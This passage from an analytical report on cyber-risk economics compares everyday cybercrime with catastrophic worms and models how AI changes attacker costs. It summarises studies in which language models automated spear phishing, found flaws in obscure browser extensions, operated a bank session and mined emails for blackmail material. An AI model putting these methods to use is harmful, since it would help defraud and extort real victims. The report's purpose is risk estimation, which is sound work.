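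The single-big-jump rule can still work here if the analyst counts the attack on two million victims as one event, but it fails if each victim counts as a separate draw. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) studies how dependent losses can be before the rule fails, and finds cases where a single loss explains only some of the extreme totals.

Dependence between losses can make an extreme year more or less likely. Chen and Wang cite a result for one family of dependent power-law losses, in which closer dependence makes extreme totals more likely when the average loss is finite and less likely when it is infinite. In the infinite case, losses that occur together offer fewer separate chances of an enormous one. Everyday losses have a finite average because the amount each victim can lose is limited.

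A breach at one firm can cause losses at another even if the two have no vulnerability in common. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) distinguishes common vulnerabilities from contagion, in which an attack passes from one firm to the next. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019), in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, give the example of the American retailer Target, which suffered a large data breach in 2013 because of a security hole at a supplier. Under their formula for two connected firms, if each has a 10% chance of a breach through its own systems, and half of those breaches would spread to the other firm, each firm's total chance of a breach rises to 14.5%.

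The damage can also spread to firms that no attacker reached. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites research on the American wholesale payment system, which moves large sums between banks. An attack that impaired the five most active banks would affect about a third of the network by value.

AI could make shared events more common. If many low-skill attackers ask the same few models for help, the models might direct them to the same flaw at the same time. Their victims may also depend on the same models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a vulnerability in one provider's systems could simultaneously affect every business that uses its model. In either case, treating the resulting losses as independent would understate the worst year.

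This mistake is hard to notice. Zeller and Scherer consider an insurer who has only a 50% chance of linking each claim to the shared event behind it. That insurer would expect 90 incidents in the worst year out of 200, instead of 113. But the insurer would still correctly estimate how often each client suffers an incident. Every policy would therefore be priced correctly, and the insurer would discover the mistake only in a very bad year.

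## What has cost more so far, everyday cybercrime or catastrophes, and who caused them?

The worked example assumed that everyday incidents cost $100 billion a year and catastrophes $2.9 billion. GovAI's estimate for everyday cybercrime is about five times as high, while recorded catastrophes since 2005 have averaged about $3 billion a year. Both figures are rough, but everyday cybercrime would still have cost more even if either one were off by a factor of ten.

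### The cost of everyday cybercrime

Published estimates of the worldwide cost run from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 of them before arriving at $500 billion, and GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* explains how they did it. Many headline figures come from companies that sell security products and benefit when the threat looks large. Others depend on heavy macroeconomic modelling. Lukosiute and colleagues built their own total from three sources instead:

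| Component | Source | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Money that individuals lose | A US academic survey of victims, scaled to the world | About $200 billion |
| Business losses and response costs | A representative UK government survey, scaled to the world | About $200 billion |
| Defence | Global spending on cybersecurity | About $100 billion |

Victim surveys reach people who never complained to the police, which makes them more complete than crime reports. The weak point is that the total is extrapolated from Western countries by GDP, as if businesses in Indonesia lost the same share of national income as businesses in Britain. Surveys also give unreliable totals when losses are heavy-tailed, because one respondent with an enormous loss can noticeably raise the worldwide figure. The 90% confidence interval is suitably wide, from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

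The estimate covers hacking and also crimes that merely use the internet, such as online fraud. A person who pays a fake web shop counts as a victim even though nobody broke into a computer. A narrower count, without any losses to individuals or defence spending, still puts business losses at about $200 billion a year. The estimate leaves out indirect costs and harm to national security.

### Twenty-four catastrophes

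Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher at the University of Kent, compiled the main list of cyber catastrophes. His *Rewriting History* (2026) collects 93 cost estimates from 20 sources for 24 events between 1998 and 2024. To be included, an event had to affect many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. A $1 billion threshold would have excluded two of the 24.

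Johansmeyer chose the most credible estimate for each event and adjusted it for inflation. But ten events had only one estimate, or several identical ones that probably came from the same source. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". Johansmeyer settled on $1 billion and described the choice as "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

The 24 events cost a total of $356 billion in 2025 dollars, or about $13 billion a year. Johansmeyer's totals for four categories of event add up to $378 billion, or $14 billion a year. The lower total is probably right, since it matches his reported average of $14.8 billion per event.

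The 14 events from 1998 to 2004 account for most of this money. They cost $293 billion, more than $130 billion of it in 2003 alone. The ten events since then cost $63 billion, or about $3 billion a year.

The curve that Henderson and colleagues fitted to "cyber kittens" gives another estimate of the yearly cost. It implies an event of at least $2 billion every 4.2 years, with a tail exponent b of 0.74. If r is the largest loss counted divided by $2 billion, the expected annual loss is:

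**(1 / 4.2) × $2 billion × b / (1 − b) × (r^(1 − b) − 1)**

The terms before the last bracket come to $1.36 billion. If we count events up to $200 billion, r is 100 and the bracket is 2.31, so the expected loss is $3.1 billion a year. If we count events up to $2 trillion, r is 1,000, the bracket is 5.03, and the expected loss is $6.8 billion a year. Events between $800 million and $2 billion would add only about $0.3 billion.

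| | Loss per year |
|---|---|
| Everyday cybercrime, central estimate | $500 billion |
| Everyday cybercrime, low end of the interval | $100 billion |
| Recorded catastrophes, 1998–2004 | $42 billion |
| Recorded catastrophes, 2005–2024 | $3 billion |
| Recorded catastrophes, whole period | $13 billion |
| Cyber kittens curve, events up to $200 billion | $3 billion |
| Cyber kittens curve, events up to $2 trillion | $7 billion |

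The curve and the record since 2005 agree well, but they aren't fully independent, because Henderson and colleagues took their dollar values from Johansmeyer's list and rounded them up. If they had used his figure of $1 billion for the MOVEit attack instead of $2 billion, both results from the curve would halve, and so would the maximum losses they count.

Everyday cybercrime costs far more than catastrophes in nearly every comparison. Even the low end of the interval is about eight times the average for catastrophes over the whole period, and more than thirty times the average since 2005. The early years are harder to judge because GovAI's estimate describes recent cybercrime, and far fewer people banked or shopped online in 2003. If the early worms really cost $42 billion a year, they may have cost more than everyday cybercrime did at the time.

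### Who released the worms

Seventeen of the 24 events were worms, and Halstead and Righetti investigated who was behind each worm. The table combines their findings with Johansmeyer's cost figures for the ten most expensive events, and adds WannaCry.

| Worm | Year | Cost (2025 dollars) | Who released it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | $73 billion | Probably an individual |
| MyDoom | 2004 | $72.8 billion | Probably an individual |
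| Klez | 2001 | $39.6 billion | Probably an individual |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | $32.3 billion | An individual |
| Yaha | 2003 | $21.7 billion | The Indian Snakes, a group of hackers |
| Swen | 2003 | $18.1 billion | Unknown |
| Mimail | 2003 | $17.5 billion | Unknown |
| Storm Worm | 2007 | $17.5 billion | Russian Business Network, a criminal group |
| Conficker | 2008 | $15.9 billion | A Ukrainian criminal group |
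| NotPetya | 2017 | $13 billion | Russia |
| WannaCry | 2017 | $5.2 billion | North Korea |

On these figures, individuals certainly or probably caused $226 billion of the $356 billion, or 63%. Most of the $226 billion is only probably their doing, because Halstead and Righetti are confident about only three of the individuals, the makers of ILOVEYOU, Melissa and Sasser, whose worms cost $36 billion together. Nobody has identified who made Klez, and some people think disgruntled open-source programmers released MyDoom.

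States account for less. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts their share at $40 billion in its headline but doesn't list the events. Yaha, NotPetya and WannaCry add up to $39.9 billion, so these are almost certainly the three he means. He calls Yaha possibly the only large-scale case of cyber war, because it grew out of a conflict between India and Pakistan. But Halstead and Righetti attribute it to private hackers retaliating against Pakistanis for defacing Indian websites. Without Yaha, the states' total falls to $18 billion, about 5% of the whole.

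No individual has released a worm on the list since Sasser in 2004. Halstead and Righetti think this decline is real and that better security caused it. Microsoft began issuing regular security updates in 2003, and a change to the default settings of Windows XP in 2004 raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. Email providers also got much better at filtering, which made it harder to spread worms that needed someone to open an attachment. Writing ILOVEYOU took about two person-weeks, according to a study they cite. They estimate that WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a person-year of work by people with state-level skills.

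The early worms also did a different kind of damage. Most clogged networks with traffic or used infected computers to attack particular websites. Only four of the 17 worms (ILOVEYOU, SirCam, WannaCry and NotPetya) destroyed data. Several worm writers seem to have wanted to show off, and the man behind Melissa said the damage was an accident.

Criminal groups have been more careful. Conficker infected about ten million computers, but its makers never used it for a significant attack because it had attracted too much attention from the authorities. A worm that makes money by spreading widely also draws police from many countries. Halstead and Righetti know of no criminal group that designed a worm to damage as many systems as possible.

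### Why Cyentia's figures point to states

States play a much larger role in *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020), a study by the research firm Cyentia Institute of 103 extreme losses between 2015 and 2019. State-affiliated groups caused only 20 of them, but those 20 accounted for $7.8 billion, or 43% of recorded losses. Organised criminals caused 52. The median loss was $114 million for the state-affiliated attacks and $30 million for the criminal ones.

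Much of the difference comes from the period covered. Only two of Johansmeyer's catastrophes happened between 2015 and 2019, and states caused both. Cyentia's data begin a decade after individuals stopped releasing worms on this scale. NotPetya and WannaCry account for 74% of the total cost of the seven events on Johansmeyer's list since 2009.

The two studies also select and count events differently. Cyentia included incidents with publicly reported losses of at least $20 million, then added breaches of at least 20 million records to reach its target of about 100. It found loss figures for 74 of the resulting 103 events, totalling $18 billion. It counted each affected company as a separate event, so NotPetya appears at least nine times. If we count those nine as one, states were behind 12 of 95 events, or 13%.

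The 43% depends heavily on two incidents. Without NotPetya, which accounts for $3.5 billion of the losses, the states' share would drop to about 30%. Removing only Facebook's $5.1 billion loss from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which outsiders misused people's data, would raise it to 60%. Because a single incident can change the share this much, we can conclude from it that states cause many of the largest losses, but not much more.

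The Cyentia Institute's sample also doesn't show who causes the most harm overall. About 92% of the incidents with known losses in the broader database it was drawn from cost less than $20 million, so the selection rule excludes nearly all everyday crime.

State attackers also don't always need elite skills. NotPetya and WannaCry relied on leaked exploits for flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. In Cyentia's wider set of events, stolen passwords and similar attacks on logins featured in 46, more than any other technique, and attacks that used publicly known flaws accounted for almost half of the losses. So the attacker's identity is a poor guide to the skills AI would have to supply.

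### The trouble with the early figures

Many of the largest early estimates come from one security firm, mi2g, which never published its method. Critics accused it of spreading fear about cyberterrorism and inflating its figures to attract customers. Johansmeyer still partly relied on its estimates to choose his figures for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, which together make up 57% of his total.

Johansmeyer defends the firm partly by arguing that criticism from other experts is perhaps the best sign of its credibility. This is a weak argument, since a firm that exaggerated would be criticised too. His better argument is that even if the figures are exaggerated, they are small next to the cost of natural disasters, so they support his conclusion that cyber catastrophes are manageable. But figures that only give an upper bound can still mislead someone who wants to know which attackers caused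 the most damage.

Halstead and Righetti compared mi2g's figures with a survey of hundreds of American IT professionals by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI. According to mi2g, the damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while the losses in the survey grew 1.6-fold. If Johansmeyer's figure for 1999 had grown at the survey's rate, major attacks in 2003 would have cost about $4 billion instead of about $120 billion.

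The survey is a poor measure of total losses, because a fifth of the organisations said they did not report all intrusions to the police, and the organisations calculated costs differently. It is more useful for tracking changes over time. Estimates for individual worms also vary widely. Figures for SoBig given at a congressional hearing in November 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Melissa's creator admitted in a plea agreement to causing more than $80 million of damage, whereas Johansmeyer uses $1.3 billion before adjusting for inflation and treats the FBI's $80 million as an outlier. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were too high by a factor of ten or more.

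Dividing them by ten changes the picture considerably:

| | As listed | Pre-2005 costs divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe losses per year, 1998–2004 | $42 billion | $4 billion |
| Catastrophe losses per year, whole period | $13 billion | $3 billion |
| Share caused by individuals | 63% | 24% |
| Share caused by states, without Yaha | 5% | 20% |

The steep fall in yearly losses almost disappears, and individuals and states account for similar shares. Criminal and other non-state groups would account for the largest share, about half. That share depends on Storm Worm and Conficker, whose cost estimates are also doubtful. Storm Worm has only one estimate, and $15.9 billion is surprisingly high for Conficker, a worm that its makers never put to serious use.

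Infection counts are better evidence of what individuals could do than dollar figures. ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million computers, while NotPetya infected roughly 670,000. Whatever the damage cost, individuals could cause worldwide disruption before 2005.

### NotPetya and WannaCry

Cost estimates for the 2017 worms are only somewhat better. The usual figure of $10 billion for NotPetya comes from a former White House adviser, who published no calculation. Halstead and Righetti therefore looked for independent support and found one academic study with a clear method. It added up the losses that eight large companies reported, for a total of $1.8 billion. It then compared those companies' customers with similar firms that had no connection to the attack, and estimated that the customers had lost another $7.3 billion.

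The resulting $9.1 billion could be too high, because some of the lost sales went to competitors or were made later. It could also be too low, because the study left out governments and all companies in Ukraine, where three quarters of the infections occurred. Halstead and Righetti estimate that correcting for the missing victims would raise the total to about $17 billion.

They also made an estimate from Ukraine's losses, which its finance minister put at 0.5% of GDP, or about $1,100 per infected computer. If the cost per infection rises in proportion to a country's income per person, the worldwide total is only $2.6 billion. They put less weight on this method because nobody can check the minister's claim and the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations arbitrary. About $10 billion remains a reasonable central figure.

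The cost of WannaCry is less certain. Johansmeyer uses $4 billion, or $5.2 billion after inflation. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* cites about $8 billion. The $4 billion and $8 billion figures both appear to come from Cyence, an analytics company, but Halstead and Righetti could not find its calculations for either.

They made two estimates of their own for WannaCry's total cost. If each of its 230,000 infections had cost as much as an average NotPetya infection, about $17,000, the total would be $4 billion. They treat this as an upper bound because NotPetya did more damage to each machine. Extrapolating from the losses of England's National Health Service gives about $1 billion, the figure they use in their summary. But published estimates of the health service's losses range from £5.9 million to £92 million.

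None of this affects the comparison with everyday cybercrime. Using $8 billion for WannaCry instead of $1 billion would add $0.35 billion a year to the average since 2005.

### What the list leaves out

One of the 24 catastrophes, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, had no attacker. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer includes it because its economic effects resemble those of an attack. That makes sense for an insurer, but any total for harm by attackers should exclude it. Excluding it barely changes the annual average. Johansmeyer prefers an estimate of $1.7 billion for the outage to another of $5.4 billion, and even the larger figure is less than $0.3 billion a year when spread over the period since 2005.

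Large losses at single companies are a bigger omission. Johansmeyer excludes them because insurers reserve the word "catastrophe" for events that reach many victims. His list leaves out the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, although Cyentia puts its cost at $1.7 billion, more than MOVEit cost. To estimate what such cases would add, we can subtract NotPetya and WannaCry from Cyentia's $18 billion, which leaves about $14 billion over five years, or $2.8 billion a year. Excluding Facebook's loss as well lowers the estimate to $1.8 billion a year.

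Adding these losses would bring the yearly cost of extreme events since 2005 to between $5 billion and $6 billion. The true figure may be higher, because Cyentia used conservative public estimates and found no cost estimate for 29 of its events. GovAI's $200 billion figure for businesses may also include some of these costs. Either way, extreme events would remain a small fraction of the total.

Espionage is the hardest omission to correct. Halstead and Righetti cite an official American estimate that China's theft of security clearance files cost $760 million, slightly below Johansmeyer's threshold. But the files' value to China has no market price, so a comparison in dollars understates the harm states cause by an unknown amount.

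### A record without a worst case

The strongest objection to comparing costs so far is that they leave out catastrophes that haven't happened. In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which a broad attack on the global financial system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. A 2015 Lloyd's study estimated that an attack that blacked out the northeastern United States would cost from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion.

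Johansmeyer accepts that the methods behind these scenarios may have some merit but finds it hard to give them much credibility. The scenarios extrapolate a very long way from few past events. The $3.5 trillion is nearly 50 times the cost of SoBig, the most expensive event on his list, and SoBig's figure is probably inflated. In *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (2025), Johansmeyer adds that much cyber damage is reversible. After a hurricane, crews have to reach and repair tens of thousands of physical sites, often through debris. Natural disasters cost $318 billion in 2024 alone, nearly as much as all 24 cyber catastrophes together.

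Some cyber damage can't be undone, though. According to a Ukrainian official, NotPetya hit about a tenth of the country's computers, and half of those were beyond repair.

Other modelled scenarios produce much smaller losses than those from Lloyd's. Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, and two colleagues modelled six extreme attacks and failures using the same method. They assumed that part of an industry stops working, then traced the effect on industries that depend on it until everything recovers. The most damaging scenario, an attack on hospitals, would cost the United States $62 billion. A coordinated attack on several sectors, including energy, manufacturing and finance, would cost $24 billion to $47 billion. These figures cover only one country, but they are still far below $3.5 trillion.

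The hospital scenario could also cost as little as $6 billion if recovery were quick, so the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Eling thinks past losses alone can hardly show how bad an extreme event could be, because attackers change their methods and victims often conceal incidents. Johansmeyer's complaint about missing data therefore applies to low estimates as well as high ones.

WannaCry infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours before a researcher triggered its kill switch. Halstead and Righetti calculated the damage if it had kept spreading at that rate and no computer had had the relevant security update. Within eight more hours, it would have infected 24 million computers and cost $210 billion. Within 13, it would have infected 444 million and cost $3.9 trillion. They consider the larger results too high and settle on about $100 billion for a worst-case version. Still,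 the record is short and includes one near miss of this kind, so it is not very reassuring.

A $3.5 trillion event would have to happen once every seven years on average to match the $500 billion a year that everyday cybercrime costs. If it did, there would be less than a 2% chance of getting through the 27 years from 1998 to 2024 without one, so we can fairly safely reject a rate that high.

But everyday cybercrime may cost only $100 billion a year, and a $3.5 trillion event every 35 years would match that. At that rate, the chance of going 27 years without one is about 46%. Extending the cyber kittens curve to $3.5 trillion gives roughly one event every thousand years, which raises that chance to 97%. The record so far, with no such event in 27 years, is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower rate.

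## Does harm grow in proportion to the number of attackers?

In the four-factor calculation, doubling the number of attackers doubles the expected loss only if the other three factors stay the same, and they often change. New attackers compete with existing ones for the same victims, and mass attacks prompt defences that protect everyone. But AI can also make it worthwhile to attack people and firms that criminals used to ignore, and harm can then rise as fast as the number of attackers, or faster.

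The newcomers may also be less skilled than existing attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) therefore uses a separate success rate for the attempts that AI adds. For the most difficult intrusions, this rate is below the existing average because most newcomers fail. The paper also warns that the number of attacks may come to depend on AI's capabilities rather than the number of attackers.

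### Mass mailing and targeted attacks

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, divides attacks by how their costs grow. A scalable attack, such as a spam campaign, costs hardly any more when it reaches twice as many people. A targeted attack takes work on each victim, so twice as many victims cost twice as much. The reward has the same form in both cases:

**Reward = people attacked × share who fall for it × average taken from each victim**

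Herley's example is a spam campaign of 350 million emails that brought in $2,800. If it only broke even, each email cost $0.000008. An attacker who spent an hour on each target, with that time valued at the minimum wage, could attack 386 people for the same $2,800. In an experiment that Herley cites, 72% of people fell for targeted phishing emails and 16% for generic ones, so targeting was 4.5 times as effective. But the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people, so the targeted attacker would have to take about 200,000 times as much from each victim to earn the same.

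Targeted attackers therefore need a few victims who are far richer than the rest, and a way to identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough to provide such victims (Herley says that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth), but that concentration also means that almost nobody is worth an hour of an attacker's time. This helps explain why so many people neglect basic security and come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer who uses his dog's name as his password. An attacker might occasionally get into an account by using a dog's name, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

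AI has made this sort of research cheap. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that looks up a person online, writes a profile and sends a personalised email. It cost about four cents per email, while the same work took 34 minutes by hand. They tested it on 101 volunteers, who did not know they would receive phishing emails. The AI's emails got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same as emails by human experts. A generic email got 12% to click. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a lower cost of $0.002 to $0.004 for emails based on social media posts.

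The table applies these costs to Herley's example. It assumes that targeting always works 4.5 times as often as spam.

| Method | Cost per target | Targets for $2,800 | Amount needed per victim, compared with spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass spam | $0.000008 | 350 million | The same |
| An hour's work by hand | $7.25 | 386 | 200,000 times as much |
| AI that researches each target | $0.04 | 70,000 | 1,100 times as much |
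| AI that writes from social media posts | $0.003 | 930,000 | 80 times as much |

Targeting is still much more expensive than the spam was. Herley calculated that personalising the spam campaign would be profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email. Even the cheapest AI method costs a hundred times that.

Phishing can bring in more per victim than spam, though, and delivery is no longer so cheap. Heiding and colleagues estimate that getting past spam filters costs about one cent per email, because senders have to keep buying new web domains. A generic email costs one cent and an AI-targeted one costs five. Targeting raises the click rate by 42 percentage points, so it pays if a click is worth more than about ten cents. They assume that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a theft, averaging $136, which makes a click worth between 82 cents and $10.74.

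Those conversion rates come from legitimate marketing, and the calculation leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. But generic emails would be the better choice only if a click were worth less than an eighth of the low estimate.

Cheap attacks also make it easier to choose victims, because the attacker can afford more misses. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, imagines an attack that is profitable against only one person in 10,000. If the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, he needs a sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. Such signs are rare; a positive mammogram is only about 14 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it. If AI made each attempt a hundred times cheaper, one success in 2,000 would be enough, and the sign would need to be only five times more common among profitable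 victims.

### Competition for the same victims

All these attackers draw on a limited amount of money. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishers to fishermen who share a fishing ground open to everyone. Each phisher leaves less for the others, because victims have less money left and guard it more carefully. People keep taking up phishing until it pays no better than their other options.

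Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on the total. Suppose that phishers would earn an average of $40,000 a year if there were hardly any of them, and that this average falls by $400 for every thousand who join.

| What phishers could earn elsewhere | Number of phishers | Total stolen per year |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 25,000 | $750 million |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | $1 billion |
| $10,000 | 75,000 | $750 million |
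| $4,000 | 90,000 | $360 million |

If phishing becomes easy enough for people with worse job prospects, the market moves down the table. The first doubling in the number of phishers raises the total stolen by only a third, and further growth in their number reduces it. Herley and Florêncio conclude that a surge in phishing can indicate that it pays badly. They also suggest that experienced phishers who find it unprofitable may sell their tools to beginners who have heard stories of easy money.

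They believed that phishing had already peaked, partly because two thirds of the population had received phishing emails. This is weak evidence, because there could still have been plenty left to steal after phishers had contacted most people.

Herley and Florêncio estimated that Americans lost $61 million a year to phishing, about a fiftieth of a widely quoted survey figure. But they multiplied the number of victims by the median loss of $200, which can greatly understate the total when a few victims lose far more than the rest. The average loss in the same survey was $886, which would give about $270 million. They distrusted the average because some victims exaggerate. In another survey, including one person's claimed loss of $485,000 would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion.

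Competition also limits only what criminals take, which can be a small part of the harm. WannaCry's victims paid about $250,000 in ransom, according to Murphy and Stone, while GovAI's low estimate of the damage is $1 billion. If the number of attackers doubled, they could take the same total amount and still leave twice as many firms with computers to repair.

### Victims who were not worth attacking

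The fishing comparison assumes that the fishing ground stays the same size. AI could enlarge it, and Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explain how with a simple formula:

**Value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and writing the exploit**

Finding a flaw in a program with 10,000 users is easier than finding one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. Attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software and ignored obscure programs, even those with poor security. If AI makes flaws easy to find, obscure programs become worth attacking too.

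Carlini and colleagues tested this on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19, three of them highly severe. The search cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw. To recover that, an attacker would need to make at least nine cents from every user of a 1,000-user extension, not counting the cost of checking the flaws and writing exploits. The researchers judged this too expensive to be worthwhile, but expected prices to fall. They also reported that a newer small model found passwords in emails more accurately than the original GPT-4, at a hundredth of the price.

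Many firms are exposed for a similar reason. The UK survey that Murphy and Stone cite on slow updates also found that only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Even large firms can be slow to fix known flaws. Equifax's security staff knew about the flaw that let attackers in, but they missed one old system that had it and then took 76 days to notice the intrusion.

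Such delays matter more as attackers get faster. Surnow reports in *Who Pays?* that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer most, partly because Anthropic gave access to Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, to only about 50 organisations at first and about 200 later.

Harm can grow faster than the number of attackers if each attacker also hits more victims. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and lets each one hit ten times as many victims. Even if all the attackers switch to small firms that lose only a fifth as much per attack, total harm quadruples.

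Murphy and Stone add that AI could weaken deterrence. Investigators often identify attackers by their reused code, working hours and habits, and an automated attack may reveal none of these. People who now avoid cybercrime for fear of arrest might then take it up. This effect is harder to assess than the fall in costs, because investigators will also have better tools.

### Turning access into money

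Thieves who steal bank passwords need "money mules" to turn them into cash, because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. A mule receives a transfer and sends the money on in a form that the bank cannot recover. Herley says that a mule is good for only one or two transfers before the bank starts reversing them, and that the supply of mules limits how much thieves can steal. A gang with 100 mules who can each handle two transfers can empty 200 accounts, whether it has stolen 1,000 passwords or 100,000. Doubling the number of password thieves would therefore mainly lower the price of stolen passwords and add little to the amount of money stolen.

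AI can do some of the work between gaining access and getting paid. Carlini and colleagues had Claude operate a bank's website from inside a customer's session and send $500 to an address they chose. It made 11 clicks, filled in seven fields and used about $3 of computing. But the bank asks for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient, so the attack would not have worked on a real customer. A thief would also have needed an account to receive the money.

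Extortion doesn't need money mules because the victim sends the money. Most ransomware makes the same threat to everyone, but AI could look for whatever each victim would pay most to keep private. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and it correctly inferred that one of them was having an affair with a colleague. Processing all the emails with that model would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. That is too much to spend on everyone with an infected computer, but little compared with what some people would pay to keep a secret.

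Romance scams show how far criminals have got with AI. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of whom had been trafficked and forced to work there. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and chatted with them for weeks to win their trust. The other 13% included managers, money launderers, technical staff and the senior staff who persuaded victims to put money into fake cryptocurrency investments.

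The chat is the easier part to automate. In a week-long experiment, 22 volunteers each exchanged messages with a person and an AI, believing both were human. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). The sample is tiny. The human partners also had only six hours of training, so experienced scammers might do better.

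All 34 insiders interviewed since late 2024 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. But none of the 145 insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, and they said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for AI models directly. They also thought the final stage was too important to automate. If AI took over all the chat, the same senior staff would have more victims ready to pay than they could handle. The gang could train more specialists, but its income would then grow with their number rather than with the number of conversations.

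This bottleneck does not affect attackers who want to destroy data or cause disruption, because they have no need to get paid.

### When attacks and defences both multiply

Mass attacks are easy to notice, and one victim's report can protect others. When Heiding and colleagues looked for an ordinary spam email to use in their experiment, email programs kept blocking the ones they tried, often because other people had already reported the same text or links.

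AI can weaken this protection by making every message different, but it can also improve detection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged no legitimate ones, although the test included only 18. Romance scams are harder to catch because most of the conversation is innocent. The filters that Gressel and colleagues tried detected none of them.

Cheaper attacks are also harder to deter. In the model in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), attacking becomes unprofitable once defenders block more than a share 1 − c/b of attempts, where c is the cost of an attack and b is the gain from a successful one. If an attack costs $1 and a successful one brings in $10, defenders have to block more than 90% of attempts. If AI cuts the cost to ten cents, they have to block more than 99%.

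Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks whether defenders can keep up as the number of attacks rises. When a worm or a botnet tries the same trick repeatedly, a target that withstands the first attempt will usually withstand the rest, so more attempts make little difference. AI could make each attempt different. If a target has n defences, each of which fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

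**L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N**

An attempt succeeds only if every defence fails, which has probability pⁿ. The rest of the formula gives the chance that this happens at least once in N attempts. In Lohn's example, p, the chance that a given defence fails, is 0.43. The table shows the chance of a breach for different numbers of attempts and defences.

| Independent attempts | 10 defences | 15 defences | 20 defences |
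|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.00002% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 5 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 18% |

While the chance of a breach is small, it rises in proportion to the number of attempts. Once a breach is almost certain, further attempts hardly matter. Each added defence offsets about a 2.3-fold rise in attempts, so 16 or 17 would offset a millionfold rise. Lohn concludes that small improvements in defence can offset enormous increases in attacks.

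The result is similar if the defences only slow attackers down while defenders look for them. If attackers and defenders speed up equally, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers have time for more attacks. A few more defences can again offset the extra attacks.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so a defence they break stays broken until someone catches them. If there are 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance that at least one of 100,000 such attackers succeeds is just under 5%. Doubling the number of attackers nearly doubles that chance, while doubling the number of defences cuts it to about one in 100 million.

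These results depend heavily on the defences being independent. If one attempt in 10,000 gets around all of them at once, for example with an administrator's stolen password, then 5,000 attempts have about a 39% chance that at least one succeeds, however many defences there are. Lohn's model may also be too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out how repairs after one attack protect against other attackers.

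Attackers can use AI to weaken the defences too. In the model from *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), they gain more from weakening defences when the target has invested more in them, because there is more to undermine. In Lohn's formula, raising p from 0.43 to 0.5 makes a single attempt about five times as likely to get through ten defences, and about 24 times as likely to get through twenty. The extra layers still help, but much less than if p had stayed the same.

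Lohn's result also describes only what defenders could achieve. The firms that Murphy and Stone worry about are not adding defences as attacks increase. Such firms tend to spend more only after an attack succeeds, so harm may rise roughly in proportion to the number of attacks at first and more slowly later.

More attackers are most likely to add harm when they reach victims no one else has attacked, vary their methods, and can get paid without money mules or scarce specialists, all before defences improve. Ransomware against small firms that are slow to install updates meets these conditions fairly well, since the victim pays the attacker directly and many such firms have never been attacked. Sending everyone the same phishing email to steal bank passwords meets almost none of them, so twice as many people doing it would probably steal much less than twice as much.

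## How much harm do risk models expect AI to add at each end?

SaferAI and GovAI have both tried to quantify the harm AI adds to cyberattacks. SaferAI modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, while GovAI modelled one kind of catastrophe, a worm that destroys data. Neither group compared many small attacks with a few enormous ones, but we can do this by comparing their results with the cost of everyday cybercrime.

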